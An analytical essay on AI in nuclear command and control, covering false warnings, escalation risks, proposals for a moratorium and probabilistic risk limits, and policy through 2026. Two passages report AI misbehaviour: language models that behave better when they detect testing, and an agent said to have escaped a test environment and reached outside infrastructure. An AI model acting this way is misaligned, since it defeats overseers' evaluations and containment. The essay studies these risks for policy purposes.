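The opposing argument concerns "synthetic foresight", detailed scenarios of future crises that generative AI produces and planners start to treat as forecasts. Repeated simulations can make a very unlikely disaster seem normal. A model can also make an ambiguous act look like proof of hostile intent. When Iran struck an American base in Qatar in 2025, it limited the attack to avoid casualties and signal restraint, but a model without the political context might have classified it simply as aggression. Each side may also react to the other's precautions and so bring about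 the crisis its model described.

Suppose a model simulates a Taiwan crisis 1,000 times and 300 runs end in nuclear use. The 30% describes the model, its training data and the rules of the simulation. If an analyst copies it into a threat assessment as a 30% risk of nuclear war, commanders may raise the alert level. China may then read the alert as preparation for an attack and raise its own alert level, which makes the original estimate look right.

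This argument is still theoretical. It relies largely on fictional scenarios, and its proponents document no real case in which simulated odds changed a state's nuclear posture. Human analysts also make the opposite mistake. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, found that intelligence analysts had been reluctant to make bold predictions, and unlikely scenarios might help with that. The two positions are compatible if planners keep training separate from forecasting, because training needs variety and seeing rare events too often does little harm there. The Petrov-style experiment also suggests using hallucinations more directly, to let operators practise catching them.

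### How rivals judge each other's AI

Governments can misjudge a rival's machines as well as their own. Saltini describes a security dilemma in which a state that can detect enemy movements unusually quickly may feel more secure, but its rivals may then develop ways to disrupt or deceive the system, making its warnings less reliable. Rivals can react this way even to AI that doesn't work or doesn't exist, because they respond to what they believe about it.

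Two states can also attach different meanings to the same act. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) focuses on Russia, where "strategic deterrence" covers continuous military and non-military pressure in peace as well as war. An American AI model built on Western ideas of deterrence might classify a Russian warning as preparation for an attack. The resulting escalation would be inadvertent, since both sides' systems would have worked as intended. Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about what AI Russia uses.

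Zatsepina also considers ways AI could stabilise deterrence, such as better threat analysis and help with verifying arms control, but thinks they depend on transparency and trust that rivals now lack. This is true of shared verification but less true of a state's own warning system, because fewer false alarms make a mistaken launch less likely whether or not the state's rivals trust it.

Fear of a rival's AI matters most when it changes how quickly a state is prepared to fire. A government that believes AI will help an enemy find its mobile launchers and submarines comes under pressure to adopt launch on warning. It then has only minutes to decide whether to fire in response to a false alarm that it could once have waited out.

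The strength of this pressure depends on the arsenal. In a June 2025 study for SIPRI, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer expect large and varied nuclear forces to remain fairly secure in the near term, but smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. They think China's nuclear build-up is probably partly a response to advanced American conventional weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon claims that China is moving towards being able to launch a counterstrike before incoming missiles explode. China's own account mentions better early warning and rapid response but does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. Neither source shows that AI caused the change.

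### Errors from outside nuclear command

The SIPRI study is mainly about military AI with no formal nuclear role. It starts from entanglement, the sharing of equipment between nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missile attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An AI error in a conventional war can therefore affect nuclear decisions in two ways.

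Generative AI can distort a state's view of its enemy. The study separates decision-support systems that describe a situation from those that predict what will happen and those that recommend what to do. Even a purely descriptive system can push a commander towards escalation through its wording or layout. Prediction is more reliable for a missile's point of impact than for an enemy's intentions, which cannot be observed directly. The study cites the simulation by Rivera and colleagues as evidence that language models escalate more than humans do, but that simulation had no human participants to compare them with.

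An error can also distort the enemy's view of the state that made it. If a targeting model labels a nuclear warning radar as an ordinary air-defence radar and a commander approves the strike, the enemy cannot know that the strike resulted from a labelling mistake. Ukraine has deliberately used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such a strike does not automatically lead to nuclear war. The same strike by the United States during a direct war with Russia would be far more alarming, because it could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

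Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest that requiring several people to authorise nuclear use could reduce these risks. France, Russia and the United States give the decision to one leader, while China may require a collective body to agree. Someone in a group is more likely to doubt a warning than a single leader is, but only if the members' information does not all come through the same AI system.

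## A moratorium or a limit on accident risk

Governments have responded to these dangers mainly by promising to keep humans in control, but the promises differ in scope. The 2022 statement by France, the United Kingdom and the United States covers both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the information that feeds into it. The statement Biden and Xi made in November 2024 covers only the decision, which leaves out the warning systems and intelligence summaries that shape what a leader believes.

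According to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have no clear official position on AI in nuclear systems. Pakistan accepted the 2022 wording in 2024, when it backed the outcome document of the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Saltini notes that China attended the summit but did not sign the document.

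Human control is harder to verify than the number of missiles in silos, because inspectors would have to watch a warning crew at work and see whether its officers examine the software's output or simply approve it. Inspectors would also lack an agreed standard, since Su and colleagues find that states have yet to define which actions must remain under human control. One government may want a person to approve each step, while another may accept a supervisor who can interrupt the system ("human on the loop").

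Saltini's main objection would still apply even if every state signed and kept such a pledge, because the people in the Taipei scenario are in control and still act on a false report.

### Sorting systems by risk

Saltini's 2023 report for the ELN proposed a framework for telling dangerous uses of AI from tolerable ones. A system's risk depends on both the model and where a state uses it.

Saltini lists five technological factors. Transparency is how well people can understand how a model reaches an output. Generalisability is how many kinds of task it can handle, performance is how well it does them, and scalability is how much it improves with more data and computing power. Reliability covers hallucination, exposure to cyberattack and misalignment. The framework then grades the place where the model would be used according to the impact of a failure there.

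| Impact | Uses that Saltini lists |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring system health, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying launch preparations, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

The last factor is autonomy, which has three levels. Light automation covers a single task. A semi-autonomous system does more but leaves crucial decisions to a person, and a fully autonomous one decides and acts without anyone intervening.

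A small neural network that predicts when a transmitter will fail belongs in the low-impact row, with light automation. Its workings may be opaque, but it does one job, engineers can test it against maintenance records, and a mistake usually wastes some of a technician's time. An LLM that proposes responses to a reported attack is opaque, general and prone to hallucination, and its impact is high. It is semi-autonomous if the president must approve any response.

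Those two are easy to rank, but harder cases need a scoring formula, which Saltini left for later work. Suppose a new warning model is more accurate than the old one but harder to interpret. The framework treats growing capability as a source of new risks, but accuracy also prevents false alarms. Without weights for each factor, two analysts could apply the framework to this model and disagree about whether to install it.

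The model in the Taipei scenario also fits the table poorly. It analyses sensor data, which the table rates as moderate risk, yet its error starts a nuclear war. Elsewhere in the report, Saltini says that an opaque, hallucination-prone vision model would be high-risk in satellite image analysis, so the table's rows seem to be a first sketch.

### The proposed moratorium

Saltini meant the framework to support a moratorium, and the two 2023 texts describe different versions of that moratorium. Under the Saltini commentary's proposal, all nine nuclear-armed states would stop putting neural networks into critical NC3 systems, starting with talks among the five recognised by the NPT. The report's proposal covered only those five states, and only the use of LLMs and other foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) in the areas where integration is riskiest.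 The Taipei model could fall outside this narrower ban if it were a specialised network and "sensor data analysis" stayed in the moderate row.

The conditions for ending the pause vary even more. Under the report's proposal, the pause would last until the models become "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks are solved. No one knows whether a large network can ever meet that standard, so the pause might be permanent. The commentary starts with a similar condition but ends with two easier ones. States could lift the moratorium once interpretability and reliability had improved substantially, or once they had a robust set of criteria for using neural networks in NC3, which diplomats could agree on without any technical progress.

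Saltini cites the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests as a precedent. The moratorium pushed weapons scientists towards computer simulations and subcritical experiments, which stop short of a nuclear explosion. It also helped bring about American support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though the treaty has still not entered into force. The example shows that a state can pause a military practice it values and find substitutes. But the United States had already carried out more than a thousand tests, so it gave up relatively little. Seismometers can also detect an underground explosion from another continent, while no comparable tool can detect a neural network on a military server.

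Saltini expected the main objection to be that a pause would hold back a useful technology. She replied that competition for military advantage was already pushing states to deploy AI too early. That competition is a reason for all states to stop together, but it also gives each one a motive to cheat, and the others would struggle to find out.

### Lessons from reactor regulation

The December 2024 article with Pan takes its model from the regulation of civil nuclear power. American regulators at first told reactor builders which safety features to install, without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 began to change this by estimating the probability of whole sequences of failures. Regulators used the method more after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

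They also moved towards performance-based rules, which set a required result but leave the method open. Saltini and Pan give the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or by an automatic device. In 1986, the commission set a benchmark for reactors that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

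Saltini and Pan want nuclear-armed states to adopt the same kind of rule. States would first agree that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk of nuclear use. They would then express this goal as a numerical limit, such as a chance of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Each state could meet the limit with any mix of AI, older software and human checks.

The goal and the limit can conflict. If a state's present system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental launch each year, an AI model that reduced it to 1 in 100,000 would meet the goal but still exceed the limit by a factor of a hundred. A state with a very safe system could add a model that raised its risk, contrary to the goal, and stay under the limit. Saltini and Pan do not say which should take priority. The limit is only ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark, although an accidental launch could kill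 vastly more people than a reactor accident.

### Working through an event tree

The main tool is an event tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Saltini and Pan sketch one that begins with a hallucinated threat. Backup systems may correct the data automatically, and operators may catch the error by checking the source. If both fail, the false threat becomes the basis for strike recommendations.

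They give no probabilities, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the AI reports a false attack once every ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. Backup sensors fail to correct the report 1% of the time, operators miss it 5% of the time, and leaders act on what reaches them 1% of the time. The yearly rate of accidental launches is then

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0000005,

or 5 in 10,000,000. That is five times the limit, and it counts only one way for an accident to start. The limit applies to the total from all of them, including hacked data and broken sensors.

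| Illustrative case | False attacks a year | Backup sensors fail | Operators miss it | Leaders act | Launches per 10,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Automation bias | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 |
| Backup shares the AI's flaw | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 250 |
| All three safeguards weaken together | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 25,000 |
| Leaders have more time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

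In the second case, operators have come to trust the system and miss half of its false reports. The risk rises tenfold, even though a human is still in the loop and the AI makes no more errors than before. The method's clearest advantage over a pledge is that it includes the quality of the human check in the calculation.

### Measuring a one-in-ten-million risk

The four figures can be multiplied only if each one accounts for the failures before it. The starting case assumes that the backup sensors almost always catch the AI's mistakes. If their signals pass through the same fusion model, they may miss half of those mistakes, as in the third case. In the fourth case, the sensors' agreement with the AI also makes operators and leaders less careful, and the risk becomes 1 in 400 a year. Backups at a nuclear reactor can also fail together. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the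 backup generators.

Experience can't show that the yearly risk of an accident is below 1 in 10,000,000. If a system runs for *n* years without an accident, a standard rule of thumb puts the yearly risk below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so showing a risk that low would take about 30 million accident-free system-years. The nuclear-armed states have together accumulated roughly 500 state-years without an accidental nuclear launch, which by the same rule shows only that the risk for each state is below about 1 in 170 a year.

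An event tree is supposed to avoid this problem by splitting a tiny probability into larger ones that people can measure. About 300 realistic trials without a failure would support the 1% figure for the backup sensors, and a military could run that many. It could also test operators in a simulator, though they would know that no real attack was under way. The last figure, for the president, is the weakest because there are too few presidents to test.

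Tests of AI have a similar weakness. Recent language models often detect that they are being tested, and some behave better when they do, so a decision-support model might look safer in trials than it would be in a crisis. A network that sorts heat signals can't detect tests, but its results will still mislead if the trials leave out wartime conditions. Tampering is even harder to put into the tree, because an attacker looks for the weakest branch and waits for a critical moment, so it can't be given an average rate as sensor failures can.

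Secrecy is another problem for a limit on accident risk. A reactor's owner has to show its safety case to a regulator that can refuse a licence, but no outside body has that power over a nuclear command system. A government that published its event tree would also show its enemies which sensors to deceive. Saltini and Pan object that rigid rules about AI would be "exceedingly difficult to verify", but a calculated probability would be at least as hard for a rival to check, because the rival would need to trust every figure used to calculate it.

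Saltini and Pan concede much of this. They write that human error, organisations and safety culture are hard to assess with this method, and that reactor regulators have kept some fixed requirements for this reason. They want nuclear command to keep layers of independent safeguards too. States might find that they cannot calculate the risk with confidence, or that the lowest achievable figure is still too high, but Saltini and Pan think the exercise would still be worthwhile because it would expose the weakness of relying on human control alone.

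That is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but it supports the number less well. An event tree can show that a shared fusion model is dangerous or that operators need better training even if its total is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but a treaty limit of 1 in 10,000,000 works only if the total is accurate.

### From banning models to setting thresholds

The 2024 article criticises bans on "certain types of frontier AI systems" as well as human-control pledges. It says such bans give a false sense of security, since they may not keep the risk below any particular level and do not adapt as technology changes. The moratorium Saltini had proposed a year earlier was a ban of this type.

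Saltini's later texts keep the newer position. A January 2025 article on nuclear strategy under Trump recommends probabilistic risk assessment and states that such assessments "are not about slowing down technological progress". The February 2025 policy brief recommends that the EU fund research that could lead nuclear-weapon states to agree on risk thresholds. Neither text mentions the moratorium or explains its absence.

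Some of the change is in emphasis. The 2023 report already discussed thresholds for excluding high-risk systems, and under the commentary's proposal the moratorium would have ended once states had criteria for deployment. A numerical limit could be one of those criteria, with the moratorium in force until states can apply it.

How much the two remedies differ in practice depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a state must show that a model keeps its accident risk under 1 in 10,000,000 before installing it, hardly any model near the launch decision could pass today, and the threshold would work like a moratorium. If critics must show that the model breaches the limit, they could rarely do so because of secrecy, and the threshold would block few models. Saltini and Pan say that a state must change its system when the calculated risk exceeds the limit. They do not say what it should do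 when no one can calculate the risk, which is the more likely situation.

### Policy by late 2026

No nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted either remedy, and diplomats have had trouble agreeing even on human control. Saltini had hoped the 2026 NPT Review Conference would take up the subject. The conference's first draft called on states to maintain human control over nuclear weapons at all times. According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, many governments supported this and several wanted stronger wording.

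The draft of 21 May replaced this wording with a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, according to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026). InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone had opposed the earlier language on AI. The conference ended the next day without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the cause was a disagreement between the United States and Iran over a passage about Iran's nuclear programme, not AI. The next conference is due in 2031, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

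Other forums have produced more documents but few obligations. The REAIM document from Seoul is non-binding, and the United States and China both declined to endorse the declaration from the next summit, held in Spain in February 2026. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States put a human-control provision into its 2023 declaration on military AI but removed it that November. Saltini, citing confidential sources in the US government, reports that the removal was meant to win over countries that feared the wording would legitimise nuclear weapons.

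American law is narrower than the 2022 statement. Under the defence authorisation act for 2025, AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. This covers the step after the decision, but a false warning does its damage before the decision is made. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes that the Pentagon go further and test AI together with its operators, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests would provide the figure for the operators in an event tree.

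The Rome Declaration of July 2026, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), makes the most extensive demands. In it, laureates and other participants call for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. They also want nuclear states to review their safeguards against manipulation by AI, extend decision time and move away from launch on warning. The declaration does not define "reckless", so treaty drafters would still have to choose between banning kinds of model and limiting risk.

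Two responses to the declaration propose "firebreaks", technical barriers inside command systems. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association suggests talks on automatic barriers that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, along with regular reports and independent audits. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin wants layers of barriers to keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their authorised role. Gryazin cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and reached external infrastructure.

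Firebreaks would help against an AI that exceeds its role. The Taipei model stays within its intended role of reporting attacks, so a firebreak would let its false alarm through. Gryazin also proposes that leaders should know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge it, and have the time and authority to disregard it. These measures address the false alarm more directly. Taking weapons off high alert would provide some of that time. In the last row of the table, extra time makes leaders ten times less likely to act on a false report, which is enough to bring that sequence under the limit without improving the AI.
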